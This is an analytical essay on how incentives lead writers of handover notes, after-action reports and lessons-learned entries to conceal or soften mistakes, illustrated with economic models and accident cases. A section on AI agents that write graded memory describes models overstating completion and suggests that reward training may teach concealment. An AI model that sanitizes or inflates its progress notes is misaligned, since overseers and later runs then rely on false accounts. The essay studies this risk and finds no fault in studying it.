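# How incentives shape handover notes and lessons-learned records, and what this suggests about AI agents that write graded memory

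## The records and who judges their writers

Organizations ask people to write down what the next person should know. An operator leaves a handover note for the following shift, an army unit sends a report up the chain after an exercise, and an engineer files a short account of a failure for other projects. Writers often have something to lose from these records. A supervisor may think less of them for what a record reveals, and an investigator may read it after an accident, so writers sometimes soften or leave out what the reader most needs. Some AI systems now write similar notes for their own later runs, and researchers have begun to train them with scores that depend on the notes.

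An accident at Syracuse, New York, shows how an honest handover note can expose its writers' own mistakes. Ground staff were handling the bags for a Northwest Airlines DC-9 when their belt-loader's engine stopped, and a senior ground agent decided to push the loader away from the aircraft with a luggage tug. The tug entered the safety zone around the aircraft, against regulations, and its cab touched the fuselage. An honest note would have warned the flight crew of possible damage, but it would also have recorded the broken rule and the names of the people who broke it. According to FlightGlobal, US investigators determined that the ground staff covered up the accident and let the jet leave for Detroit, and it lost cabin pressure on the way.

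### Three kinds of record

Handover notes, after-action records and lessons-learned entries differ mainly in how distant the reader is from the writer. The table lists spoken and written after-action records separately.

| Record | Who writes or speaks | Who reads or listens | How soon | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handover note | The person leaving a task | The person taking it over | Minutes or hours | Safe continuation of the work |
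| After-action review (AAR) | Everyone who took part | The same people | The same day, if possible | Agreement on what happened and what to change |
| After-action report | The unit or its leader | Superiors, and units that follow | Days or weeks | A lasting account for people who were absent |
| Lessons-learned entry | Someone with experience of one project | People on other projects | Months or years | Fewer repeated failures, more repeated successes |

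Of these records, the handover note has the reader closest to its writer. HSE's *Shift handover*, guidance from the British workplace safety regulator, divides a handover into preparation by the outgoing staff, an exchange between the two crews, and a cross-check by the incoming staff as they assume responsibility. HSE wants the crews to talk face-to-face as well as write things down, and to share responsibility for the exchange. The incoming staff can then check what the writer says by asking questions such as "how nearly finished?" If the two shifts never meet, the incoming staff can't ask and must rely on the text alone.

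The difference between after-action reviews and after-action reports matters for incentives. The review is a structured discussion, soon after an event, of what was planned, what happened, why, and what to change. The report is a document that someone sends to superiors or files afterwards. Garvin (2000), in *The U.S. Army's After Action Reviews*, describes how the first Army unit in Haiti produced both: small squads discussed their work informally every day, larger sections presented a formal report after every critical mission, and platoon leaders sent their findings to commanders each week. An admission made among a few soldiers who all saw a mistake can therefore reach an officer who did not see it and who has a say in promotions. The U.S. Army's *Army Lessons Learned Program* (2016) describes a revised regulation that reinforces units' duty to write and submit after-action reports.

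Lessons-learned entries go to the most distant readers. They sit in a searchable database of short accounts, such as NASA's, and the writer may never find out whether anyone opened them. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Establishing a Lessons Learned Program* (2011) defines a lesson as knowledge or understanding gained by experience, good or bad. The lesson must also have a real or assumed effect on operations, be factually and technically correct, and identify a specific design, process or decision. The last condition is hard for a writer with something to hide, because identifying a decision usually points to the person who made it.

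### Ways of judging a writer

A writer is *reviewer-graded* when reward or penalty depends on what a reviewer thinks of the record or of the conduct it reveals. A reviewer can judge one without the other. Garvin reports that the Army keeps mistakes that soldiers admit in an AAR out of their personnel evaluations, yet he quotes an officer for whom hiding a fact had lately become "death to your career". Superiors there judge soldiers' candor but, officially at least, not the mistakes they admit. Garvin relies heavily on the Army's own officers and facilitators, who had some reason to present the practice well. The ground staff at Syracuse behaved as if they could not expect their candor to be judged separately from their mistakes.

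An *outcome-graded* writer gains or loses depending on what happens later, such as how well the reader does. A company that paid engineers a bonus whenever another project used one of their entries would be grading by outcome. Pure cases seem rare among human writers because the result comes late, it has many causes besides the note, and the writer may have moved on by then. More often, an accident suddenly exposes writers to this kind of judgment, as when the loss of cabin pressure led investigators to the damage that the Syracuse staff had concealed.

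Many writers are ordinarily not judged at all. The Energy Institute's *Human factors briefing note no. 10* reports that an HSE study of shift handovers in 16 offshore companies found some that did little or no monitoring or auditing of handovers. The study also found companies that had not defined what information the next shift needed, or had given staff no adequate training or written guidance. A thin note from such a company is weak evidence that the writer was protecting himself, because he may not have known what a good note looked like.

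One record can be judged in two of these ways at once. Suppose a fitter runs out of time, leaves a valve half reassembled, and writes exactly that in the log. His supervisor reviews the log in the morning and counts the unfinished job against him. The night crew also reads it, leaves the valve alone and has a quiet night, which counts in his favor if anyone tracks the night crew's outcomes. The supervisor's opinion usually arrives sooner and more reliably, while a quiet night looks like any other and nobody gets credit for it.

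A record can also have two audiences when only one of them grades the writer. Garvin describes how the Haiti unit wrote up its best practices as "cookbook recipes" and submitted them for review, and how the Army's training centers used them to prepare the next units. He does not report that anyone rewarded the writers according to how those units performed, so this is a record graded by reviewers, though later readers also had a stake in it.

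### Sanitized, self-serving and underused records

A record is *sanitized* when someone has removed or softened unwelcome facts in it. The obvious way to detect this is to compare the record with data that its writer did not produce. The Army's National Training Centers are unusually well equipped to do so. Garvin describes exercises for three or four thousand people, with about six hundred observers, microprocessors that log every vehicle's position, lasers that register shots and hits, and video and audio tapes of the rest. This leaves a platoon leader little room to omit a wrong turn. In the field, most of this equipment is missing, and soldiers have to reconstruct events by pooling their memories.

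Comparing records with independent data can show that events are missing without showing why. For *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services checked whether hospitals' incident systems held harm events that it had already identified from its own review of patients. According to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025), the review covered 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018, of whom 299 were harmed by their care, and 154 hospitals answered survey questions about 266 of the harm events. The hospitals' systems had missed 49 percent of the events. Staff had not considered 46 percent of the missed events to be harm, according to Open Minds' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries*. Those staff may have been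 wrong about medicine or the reporting rules without having hidden anything.

A companion memorandum, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, followed the events that hospitals did capture. Hospitals were required to report 15 of these 94 events to an outside authority, either the federal agency that runs Medicare or a state, but they reported only 5. Because the hospitals already knew about these events, the suspicion that outside review deters reporting is stronger here. But 15 events is a very small sample, and hospitals may have failed to report because they didn't know the rule rather than because they feared the consequences.

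A *self-serving* record credits the writer for successes and blames failures on other people or circumstances. Every fact in it may be correct, so instruments help less. In Garvin's example, position data can establish that a tank unit reached its checkpoint twenty minutes late. Whether the cause was a slow driver, a vague order or a bad map is a matter of judgment, and the commander who wrote the order has a stake in the answer. A better check is to interview the other people who were present, separately and in confidence, and compare their accounts of the causes with the writer's. This check is imperfect because the driver has a stake too. A pattern across many records is more convincing than any single disagreement. If one manager's reports always blame delays on suppliers and never on his own planning, a reviewer should ask the suppliers for their account of the delays.

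An *underused* record is one that its intended readers seldom consult or act on. Usage logs can show most of this by counting searches and opened entries, and a reader's later work sometimes shows whether they took the advice. Underuse is a failure by readers, but writers can cause it, because readers who have found several sanitized or empty entries have good reason to stop looking.

### Notes that AI agents write

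An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, running commands and reading the results. One complete run on a task is an *episode*. The model works from its context, the text it can take into account at one time, which the software clears when the episode ends. *How Claude remembers your project* says that each session of Anthropic's coding agent begins with a fresh context. *Agent memory* is text that an agent saves during one task and that it or another agent reads in a later one. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives the model a directory of files to create, edit and delete, and a standing instruction to record progress because "Your context window might be reset at any moment". For software projects that run over several sessions, Anthropic recommends ending each session by updating a log of what is complete and what remains. This log is in effect a handover note,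 and Osmani's *Long-running Agents* quotes Anthropic's comparison with engineers who work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the shift before. As Anthropic points out, the agent also has to choose what to save before it knows what comes next, and the next session cannot ask the previous one what it meant.

Developers can also grade these writers when training them by *reinforcement learning*, which makes behavior more likely if it earns a higher numerical reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a basic method that treats writing to memory, reading from it and deleting from it as actions, and rewards success at the task, less a small penalty for excessive reading. Developers judge these writers in much the same ways as human ones are judged. *Learning What to Remember* (2026) trains only the writer and scores its notes by how useful they later prove to a fixed reader,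 which is outcome grading. In *All-in-One Memory* (2026), a second model assesses the quality of each memory action, which is reviewer grading. MemCoE uses both, according to the summary in *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026), with one reward for the final answer and another for following a guideline. Notes in everyday use may have no grader. The scoring feature described in Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) applies to the agent's finished output, though developers can choose to review changes that a scheduled process makes to its memory.

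### Incentives and other causes

On 26 December 2005 an Alaska Airlines MD-83 lost cabin pressure while climbing out of Seattle, with a 12-by-6-inch hole in its side. A baggage handler then confessed, according to Aviation Accident Summaries, that he had "grazed the airplane" with a tug. He had not reported it at the time. AviationPros' *Alaska Airlines Jet With Fuselage Hole Lands in Seattle* says he told investigators that he did not know he had dented the aircraft. As in the Syracuse accident, a vehicle had hit the fuselage and nobody had warned the crew. The handler's account may be self-serving, but if it is true, a promise of immunity would have done little good, while a rule to report every contact, however light, might have helped a lot.

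For most bad records, it is unclear how much of the failure comes from how the writer is judged and how much from fatigue, forgetting, poor tools or not noticing that something was wrong. This has to be settled case by case before the human evidence can help predict which failures would recur in an AI agent that learns to write notes under a score. An agent has no promotion to lose, but reinforcement learning strengthens whatever raises its reward, so the failures that come from incentives are the ones to suspect first.

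Agents may be less prone than people to leaving records unread, at least when an agent writes for itself. *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II* (2026) followed a trained agent through 65 episodes in which the software replaced its context part-way through the task. The agent read back 329 of its 337 notes after exactly one replacement and never read back 3. Before training, it had written about a third as many notes. Few lessons-learned databases could match that rate of reading, but the agent had just lost its working context, and reading a note does not mean it helped. A large store of notes written by other agents on other tasks would be a harder test.

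Self-serving notes are harder to trace to a cause. Osmani observes that models "reliably skew positive when they grade their own work" and claim to be done more often than they should. Anthropic's advice on progress logs guards against this by having the agent mark a feature complete only after an end-to-end test. An overconfident log would look just like one written by an employee protecting his record. It could come from a reward for appearing finished, or from an agent that never ran the test and had no way of knowing the work was unfinished.

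## What a writer gains and loses by reporting a mistake

A writer who has made a mistake can report it in the note or leave it out. The Syracuse ground staff left theirs out, although the flight crew badly needed to know about it. People can do this without wishing the reader any harm, as the inequality below illustrates. It is not a published result, and its numbers are made up.

### A disclosure inequality

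Suppose the writer discloses the mistake. The reader reads the note with probability r and, having read it, gains B. The writer gives that gain a weight of a, where a = 0.1 means that ten units for the reader matter to the writer as much as one unit of his own. He may also have a formal share b in the reader's result, such as a bonus. But disclosure makes the reviewer think less of him, a loss of k, and writing the note takes effort c. His net gain from disclosing is therefore (a + b)·r·B − k − c.

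If he conceals the mistake, someone finds out with probability q and he pays a penalty P, so concealment is worth −q·P. He discloses if disclosure is worth at least as much as concealment, which comes to:

(a + b)·r·B + q·P ≥ k + c

The starting values are B = 100, r = 0.2, a = 0.1, b = 0, q = 0.05, P = 40, k = 10 and c = 1. The left side is then 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 + 0.05 × 40 = 4 and the right side is 11, so the writer conceals the mistake. The note would have given the reader an expected gain of 20 for one unit of writing effort, but the writer feels only a tenth of that gain and bears the whole loss of esteem.

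The table changes one value at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Left side | Right side | The writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 11 | Conceals |
| Discovery is more likely (q = 0.3) | 14 | 11 | Discloses |
| The reviewer does not hold the mistake against him (k = 0) | 4 | 1 | Discloses |
| He shares in the reader's result (b = 0.5) | 14 | 11 | Discloses |
| The reader is more likely to read the note (r = 0.8) | 10 | 11 | Conceals |
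| Writer and reader are rivals (b = −0.2) | 0 | 11 | Conceals |

The thresholds at which each change affects the writer's choice are more informative than the particular values in the table. The writer discloses once q reaches 0.225, b reaches 0.35, or k falls to 3. Raising readership alone has no effect until it reaches 0.9, because this writer gets so little from the reader's gain. Organizations that want more candid notes can therefore spend a lot on making them easier to find and see no change in what people admit.

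Readership matters much more when the writer has a stake in the result. With b = 0.5 he discloses at r = 0.2, but if r drops to 0.1 the left side falls to 8 and he conceals again. A bonus tied to the reader's success does little if hardly anyone opens the database, and low readership has been a problem for NASA's lessons-learned system. Between rivals, more reading makes the writer less willing to disclose. Two shifts that compete for one production bonus might have b = −0.2, and raising r from 0.2 to 0.8 then lowers the left side from 0 to −6.

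Promises of confidentiality or immunity work by lowering k. In Garvin's account, the Army changes both sides of the inequality. It lowers k by keeping admitted mistakes out of evaluations, and it makes P large by threatening the career of anyone who hides a fact.

### Forgiving mistakes without inviting them

If an employer sets k to zero and never holds an admitted mistake against anyone, its staff may write honest notes but make more mistakes, because k may also have made them careful. The inequality leaves out this effect because it starts after the mistake has happened, which makes setting k to zero look like the easiest repair in the table.

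Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, worked out when an employer faces this trade-off. Their paper opens with the film producer Samuel Goldwyn, who, after a run of flops, asked his staff to tell him exactly what was wrong with him and his studio, "even if it means losing your job". In their model, a worker chooses high or low effort, which the employer can't see. The worker then gets a private signal of how likely the project is to succeed and reports it to the employer, truthfully or not. The employer may act on a warning, and the worker's pay depends on the report and the outcome. Levitt and Snyder assume that both sides care only about average gains, not risk, and that pay can't fall below some minimum.

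If the employer does nothing that changes the project's outcome, getting an honest warning costs her nothing extra. The best contract pays the minimum for failure and adds a bonus for success, whatever the worker has reported. The bonus equals the cost of the extra effort divided by the increase in the chance of success. If working hard costs the worker the equivalent of 5 in pay and raises the chance of success from 50 to 75 percent, the bonus is 5 / 0.25 = 20. Reporting bad news doesn't lower his pay, so he has no reason to hide it, and the bonus still gives him a reason to work hard.

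If the employer cancels a project because of a worker's warning, nobody will learn whether it would have succeeded, and she loses her evidence of how hard he worked. If success pays 20 above the minimum, a worker who sees a 30 percent chance of success expects 0.3 × 20 = 6 above the minimum by keeping quiet, so he'll speak up only if a cancelled project pays him at least that much. A lazy worker sees bad signals more often and would collect this payment more often, so the employer has to raise the bonus for success to keep people working. Levitt and Snyder find that the best pay for a warning is less than the pay for success but more than the pay for a failure without a warning. They also find that the employer does better if she can commit to continuing some projects even though she expects them to lose money. If she can't, she may do best to give up on early warnings.

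Cancellation is the extreme case of an intervention that blurs the link between effort and result, but Levitt and Snyder note that extra resources, or even a well-timed phone call, can blur it too. Handover notes nearly always lead to some intervention, since warnings are meant to make the next crew act. If the night is quiet after the fitter warns about his half-reassembled valve, his supervisor learns little from that about how well he did his own job. Levitt and Snyder's result suggests that the supervisor should treat an admitted mistake worse than good work but better than a mistake that somebody else discovers. This is hard for a supervisor who grades by general impression, whereas the employer in the model sets payments after working out every probability in advance.

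### Sharing in the reader's result

Giving the writer half of the reader's gain also makes reporting worthwhile in the starting case, without forgiving any of the mistake. This is outcome grading, and it depends on a measure of the reader's result. So far that measure has been B, the reader's true benefit, but in practice an organization would have to use some score M, such as the number of orders the next shift completes.

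A tip can raise M and lower B. Suppose a writer considers telling the night crew to skip a slow leak test. The tip raises M by 30 because more orders get done, and lowers B by 10 because a leak may go unnoticed. With b = 0.5 and the other values as at the start, the writer's share in the score brings him 0.5 × 0.2 × 30 = 3. His concern for the reader takes away 0.1 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.2, and writing the tip takes away another 1. This leaves him 1.8 better off, so he writes the tip.

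A smaller share doesn't solve this. The writer starts to gain from the harmful tip at b = 0.2 but admits his own mistakes only at b = 0.35 or higher. Between those values the organization gets the bad tip without the admission, and above them it gets both. It needs something other than a change in b, such as a reviewer who looks for bad tips. If the writer faced the same risk for the tip as for concealment, a 5 percent chance of a penalty of 40, the expected penalty of 2 would slightly exceed his gain of 1.8.

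Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the general account of this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, an employee divides his effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure much better than others. They assume that the employee dislikes risk, that his pay rises linearly with the measures, and that effort on one task can make effort on another harder for him. A bonus on the measured task then draws effort away from the unmeasured one. For example, a fitter in the last half hour of his shift can complete a checklist or try to explain an odd noise in the compressor. If only the checklist is scored, he may leave the noise out of the handover note.

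Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is often a weaker bonus. They show that a fixed wage can be best even when good, objective measures of output exist and employees respond strongly to pay. A fixed wage works only if people will do a reasonable amount of unmeasured work without a bonus. In the inequality, that willingness can come only from a, and at a = 0.1 it is too weak for the writer to report the mistake.

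A share in the reader's result can also be seen more favorably, as a kind of warranty. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considers goods whose quality is too costly to describe or check, such as the construction of a car, but whose breakdowns are easy to observe. Buyers in his model dislike risk, and a seller of good cars can remove it with a full warranty. A seller who offers less reveals that he has something to hide. A writer who accepts responsibility for the next shift's result would similarly be vouching for his note. But Grossman assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the seller's quality. The next shift can do badly with a good note or well with a bad one, so the writer would be giving a warranty on other people's work.

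### What a reader infers from silence

Under the inequality so far, a writer who says nothing keeps the reviewer's full esteem. A suspicious reviewer would think less of that writer, and Grossman argues that silence should never help anyone. In his example, a seller has a box that holds between zero and 100 apples, and buyers know that he has counted them. He can be vague but he can't lie. If he says that the box holds at least six apples, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, since with seven he would have said at least seven and got a better price. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. He therefore does best to give the exact number.

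Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who can report or withhold each piece of data he holds. If the buyer understands the salesman's motives, the salesman hides nothing that matters to the buyer. He can always reveal everything, so whatever he reports instead must leave the buyer with an opinion of the product at least as good as the full facts would give. A buyer who understands his motives is also right on average. Because the buyer's opinion never falls below what the facts justify and matches them on average, it can't exceed them in any single case.

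If the reviewer of a note assumes the worst whenever the writer is silent, the writer gains nothing by concealing a mistake, because he loses k whether he discloses it or not. That leaves only the effort of writing on the right side, and since 4 is greater than 1, he discloses the mistake even without a promise of immunity.

Real notes don't unravel in this way because the assumptions don't all hold for them. Grossman assumes that anyone can check claims afterwards at no cost, that sellers can't get away with lying, and that buyers know the seller is informed. Milgrom's buyer can even verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom pointed out that a salesman might be able to hide how much data he has, but left that case to others.

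Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. One of his explanations is that investors can't tell whether a manager has any news. A manager without news can't prove it, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one who has none.

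Grossman's apple example illustrates how much this protects sellers who hide a low count. Suppose that half of all sellers have never counted their apples and that every number from zero to 100 is equally likely. Buyers then value a silent seller's box at about 41 apples, because many silent sellers simply don't know. Sellers who have counted 41 apples or fewer stay silent, and those who have counted more give the number. If only one seller in ten hasn't counted, the value of a silent seller's box drops to about 24 apples, and sellers who have counted 23 or fewer stay silent. Sellers hide a smaller range of low counts as ignorance becomes rarer, but as long as some sellers haven't counted, those who know they have the fewest apples still stay silent.

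Shift logs are close to Dye's case because most shifts are uneventful. Suppose that one shift in ten contains a mistake and that nobody admits to any. A reviewer who sees a blank log then thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it hides a mistake, and might take 1 unit of esteem from every silent writer instead of 10. A guilty writer therefore loses 9 more units by disclosing than by staying silent. The effort of writing raises that loss to 10, against a gain of 4, so he still conceals the mistake. The baggage handler in Seattle who told investigators that he hadn't known about the dent was claiming, like a seller who had never counted, that he had nothing to disclose, and investigators had no easy way to tell whether that was true.

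Penalties for concealment also affect how readers interpret silence. *No news is good news* models companies that face lawsuits. Their managers can disclose whenever they like, but good news costs something to disclose and bad news may come out anyway. The risk of litigation may make investors less skeptical of silence. The same could happen with handover notes. If everybody knows that hiding damage is risky, readers will more readily believe that a blank log means nothing went wrong, and a writer who hides damage anyway benefits from that added trust.

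Short notes can also leave out details the reader needs. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's pieces of data. He assumes that the pieces are independent of one another given the product's quality, and that a better reading always indicates a better product. In the equilibrium he describes, the salesman reports as many of the most favorable items as the buyer can absorb. The buyer isn't fooled, because he assumes that the missing items are no better than the worst one he has seen, but he doesn't learn what they were. This matters little to a buyer choosing a quantity, but a night crew needs to know which valve is open, and they can't work that out from knowing that the omitted items were probably unfavorable.

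### Vague notes

The apple seller can't lie, but much of what people write in a note can't be checked in the same way. Nobody can easily prove that "some vibration" should have been "severe vibration". Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a better-informed sender whose message leads a receiver to take an action that affects them both. The sender's information is a single quantity, such as the severity of a fault, and the receiver knows how the sender's interests differ from his own. In equilibrium, the sender in effect reports only a range that contains the truth. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the proof and supplied a correct one, so the result stands.

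An example with made-up numbers shows where the ranges come from. A fault's severity is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. The next shift wants to match its response to the severity, while the writer, who would like less fuss about his own work, always prefers a response 10 points lower. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from the response it wants. If the next shift believed exact figures, a writer with a fault of severity 50 would report 40. The next shift would learn to add 10, the writer would learn to subtract 20, and exact figures would soon carry no information.

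Writers can still use two words honestly, though. If "minor" covers faults up to 70 and "serious" covers those above it, readers respond to "minor" with 35 and to "serious" with 85, the middle of each range. A writer with a fault of exactly 70 would like a response of 60, which is equally far from 35 and 85, so he has no reason to prefer either word. Writers with smaller faults prefer "minor", and those with larger faults prefer "serious". But readers can't tell a fault of 5 from a fault of 65, because writers call both "minor".

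A writer can credibly distinguish more grades of severity when his interests are closer to the reader's. If he wants a response only 2 points lower than the reader does, the reader can believe as many as five grades. If he wants it 25 points lower or more, no word is believable and the reader may as well ignore the note. Crawford and Sobel show more generally that the receiver does better when the two sides' preferences are more similar, provided that they settle on the most informative of the possible equilibria. So the vague language in a log may be as precise as its readers would believe from that writer, and a template with ten grades of severity would not add much unless something also brought his interests closer to theirs.

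A writer can distort a message even when he wants nearly the same thing as the reader. In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) consider an adviser who knows the benefits of several projects and shares the decision-maker's preferences, except that he gives no weight to what she would gain by rejecting them all. When rejecting them all is moderately attractive to her, he leans toward recommending projects that look better at first glance, even if another would be better for both of them. For the same reason, an engineer with no mistake to hide and no blame to fear might write down a more conventional recommendation if he fears that readers will ignore an odd-sounding one.

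### Reviewers who already have an opinion

The loss k varies by reviewer. Admitting a mistake that confirms what a supervisor already thinks may lose the writer nothing, or even raise his standing. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) shows how this can happen even when the supervisor sincerely wants the truth. The supervisor wants the worker to put effort into finding something out, but can grade him only by subjective judgment.

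Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* describes a model in which a boss needs to estimate some number and an employee can get a better estimate by working harder. The boss also has her own rough estimate. If nobody will ever learn the true number, she can only reward the employee for coming close to her estimate. That encourages honest work as long as he doesn't know her estimate, because a careful estimate of the truth is then also a good guess at hers. Once he can find out what her estimate is, he gains more by doing that than by working on the problem.

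Suppose a supervisor has said that a pump should last another 60 days, but the fitter's inspection suggests 20. If his standing depends on how close his figure is to hers, he does best to write 60. The next shift then plans its maintenance around nothing but the supervisor's guess. In the inequality, k has grown with the distance between the note and her opinion, while B and the fitter's skill are unchanged.

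Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay so that its workers stay honest. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend weak incentives, but because strong ones lead workers to focus on whatever the employer can measure. Another reason, from Levitt and Snyder, is that a worker whose wage doesn't depend on what he announces has nothing to gain by hiding bad news.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, dispute that the firm has to choose between effort and truthful reporting. They show that a suitably designed contract can get the worker to do both. This weakens Prendergast's conclusion in theory, but probably less so as a description of workplaces, because a supervisor who reads a log and forms an impression of its writer isn't applying an optimal contract.

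*Why Yes Men* objects that Prendergast's model is unrealistic. In the model, a boss should hide her opinion until the last moment because revealing it destroys the incentive to work, but bosses who surround themselves with yes-men usually make their views well known. The essay suggests that this is because their own bosses judge them partly by whether their subordinates agree with them. That is speculation, but it fits the case of a note that passes through several levels of approval, where each reviewer also writes for someone else. Competition can have a similar effect even when employees aren't judged against a boss's opinion. *Yes Men in Tournaments*, by Nyman and Cummins, shows that employees who compete for rank may make investment decisions that agree too much with preconceived ideas.

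### Honesty, forgetting and self-deception

The inequality implies that the writer will conceal a mistake whenever doing so leaves him better off. Many people would rather not conceal one even then, and economists have begun to include an aversion to lying in their models. At the starting values, disclosure leaves the writer 7 worse off than concealment, so an aversion to concealment equivalent to 7 would be enough for him to disclose.

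It may matter whether concealment requires a lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most earlier theory by whether people can withhold facts but not lie, as in Grossman and Milgrom, or can say what they like, as in Sobel and Crawford. Ordinary writers seem to be somewhere in between. A ramp agent who would never sign a false statement might still leave a line blank. If the form had a box for "no vehicle touched the aircraft", an agent who knew about the contact would have to lie to hide it, and he would also lose the cover that Dye describes.

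An employer can save money on incentives if she knows that her workers are honest. Hafalir and Menzies, in *A Generalized Principal-Agent Model with Lying Costs*, find that if a worker's lying cost is high enough, the employer can offer him the same contract she would offer if he couldn't use his private information against her. If she doesn't know how high his cost is, some lying occurs in equilibrium. They also suggest that offering incentive contracts widely may start a "vicious circle" because of what people infer from such contracts. If so, raising b or P could make the writer less reluctant to conceal, and the table would overstate the effect of those changes. Alger and Renault mention earlier work in which deterring collusion isn't worth the expense when dishonesty is unlikely enough. That is a reason not to design every form for the least honest person who might fill it in.

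The inequality doesn't account for forgetting. A nurse who has forgotten a missed dose by the end of a shift can't decide whether to report it, and neither could the hospital staff in the HHS study who never considered an event to be harm. If a quarter of writers have forgotten their mistakes by the time they write, at most three-quarters will report them, even at k = 0. The blank notes of those who forgot also make it easier for colleagues to hide mistakes they remember, because a reader can't tell the two groups apart.

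Self-deception is harder to separate from concealment, because it changes the writer's own estimates of these values. The Syracuse staff may have persuaded themselves that the tug had done no real damage. If a writer puts B at 10 when it is really 100, the left side is only 2.2. Giving him half of the reader's gain raises it to 3.2, still far below 11, so a remedy that works on a writer who estimates B correctly fails on this one. More frequent checks may also fail. Raising q to 0.3 instead would bring the left side to 12.2, but a writer who sincerely believes he had nothing to report doesn't expect to be accused of hiding it, so the q he acts on may stay near zero however often the company checks.

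## Reports that a superior must approve

In the disclosure inequality, nobody edits the writer's note before the reader sees it. A military after-action report, however, usually passes through several reviewers first, and any of them can reword or remove an unwelcome finding. The reviewers also differ in what they stand to lose if the finding stays in.

### From the unit to the archive

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Lessons Learned Program* (2019) requires the commander responsible for an exercise or deployment to submit the report on it, so commanders are accountable for reports on their own performance. Someone more junior often writes the draft. In *Improving AMC After Action Reports*, Messer (2022) recalls from his experience as an Air Force officer that the people given this job often write something hasty to satisfy the requirement.

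Reports on exercises and contingencies have to reach higher headquarters within 45 days, or 60 for reserve units. Staff there pick out individual observations and send each one to an expert, who checks that it is accurate, applicable and complete. An observation that passes becomes a "lesson identified", and the Air Force counts it as a lesson learned only once it has led to an improvement. The reports themselves go into the Joint Lessons Learned Information System, a Defense Department database that any registered user can read.

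The last column of the table is an inference from each person's position, since the regulations don't discuss it.

| Stage | Who handles the report | What they can do to a finding | What it may cost them to let it through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | A participant, often a junior officer | Leave it out | The commander's good opinion |
| Submission | The unit's commander | Reword or delete it | Standing with his own superiors |
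| Headquarters review | Staff and the lessons-learned office | Deal with it quietly or send it higher | Their commander's reputation, and the work of a fix |
| Validation | An expert in the subject | Reject it or ask for clarification | Confidence in procedures the expert may have written |
| Release | The office that posts or publishes | Remove details or delay it | A security breach, or a complaint from someone it names |

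The Air Force tells lower levels to handle what they can and forward only what is beyond their scope. This is sensible for a shortage of radios, but a commander can also decide that a failure in his own planning is his to fix, and then nobody else hears of it. Any airman may enter an observation directly in the database, but administrators and experts still review it, and the Air Force says the process is not meant to bypass the chain of command.

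Some rules do protect writers. The Air Force bars lessons-learned offices from sharing an office with inspectors or safety staff, because inspectors give units a "report card" and lessons-learned staff are supposed to be partners. In the inequality, this lowers k, the esteem a writer loses by admitting a mistake, but only with inspectors. It doesn't help with the writer's own superiors, who both approve the report and rate the writer's performance.

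The order of the later steps matters too. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Lessons Learned Program* lists five phases: discovery, validation, resolution, evaluation and dissemination. The Air Force puts dissemination before resolution, so other units can learn of a problem before it is solved. The earlier notice is more useful to those units, but it also causes more embarrassment for whoever should have solved the problem.

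The U.S. Army's 2016 revision of its lessons-learned rules reinforced smaller units' duty to submit reports, but a 2018 directive exempted commanders of brigades (a few thousand soldiers each) and smaller units from the program. *AR 11-33 Army Lessons Learned Program* (2022) keeps this exemption. Headquarters can still order reports on particular exercises or deployments, and otherwise encourages units to submit one within 90 days. The exemption spares small units some pointless paperwork, but units with a success to show may be more willing to volunteer reports than units with a failure, and a brigade that submits nothing no longer attracts attention.

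The U.S. Army requires larger organizations to have an inspector evaluate their part in the program at least every five years. It gives the inspector eight test questions, such as whether the unit has appointed and trained a lessons manager and whether reports arrive on time. None is about whether the reports are accurate, so an organization could pass with sanitized reports that arrive on time.

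### What four approvals do to a finding

Suppose that four reviewers read a draft in turn, and each independently lets an unwelcome finding through with probability 0.8. The finding survives all four reviews with probability 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. Each reviewer passes most of what he sees and could honestly call himself open to criticism, yet more than half of the unwelcome findings never reach the archive. If favorable findings always pass, a unit that drafts five successes and five failures ends up with five successes and, on average, about two failures on file.

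Removing one of the four reviewers raises an unwelcome finding's chance of getting through only to 0.51. For nine in ten such findings to get past all four, each reviewer would have to pass more than 97 percent of them.

These figures assume that the reviewers decide independently. If all four object to the same fifth of the findings, 80 percent survive. If each objects to a different fifth, only 20 percent survive. That could happen where reviewers protect their own areas, with the commander deleting criticism of his planning, the headquarters deleting criticism of its orders, and the expert deleting criticism of the manual.

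Losses at this rate can also hide a pattern across units. The U.S. Army defines a trend as a lesson supported by at least three validated observations from several sources. Suppose five units each draft a report of the same faulty procedure. The chance that at least three reports keep the finding is 94 percent with one reviewer per report but only 33 percent with four, in which case analysts will probably conclude that one or two units had bad luck.

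The archive alone doesn't show where the findings disappeared. Three reviewers who each pass 95 percent of findings and one who passes 48 percent would also let 41 percent through. To find the strict reviewer, an auditor would need a copy of each draft as it left each reviewer.

Reviewers can make a finding useless just by softening its wording. A writer might report that a radio plan failed, and three reviewers might in turn change this to "fell short", "faced challenges" and "offers opportunities for improvement". Each change is small enough to defend as a matter of tone. Each reviewer may be changing the text to match what he thinks his own superior believes, as in Prendergast's model of yes-men.

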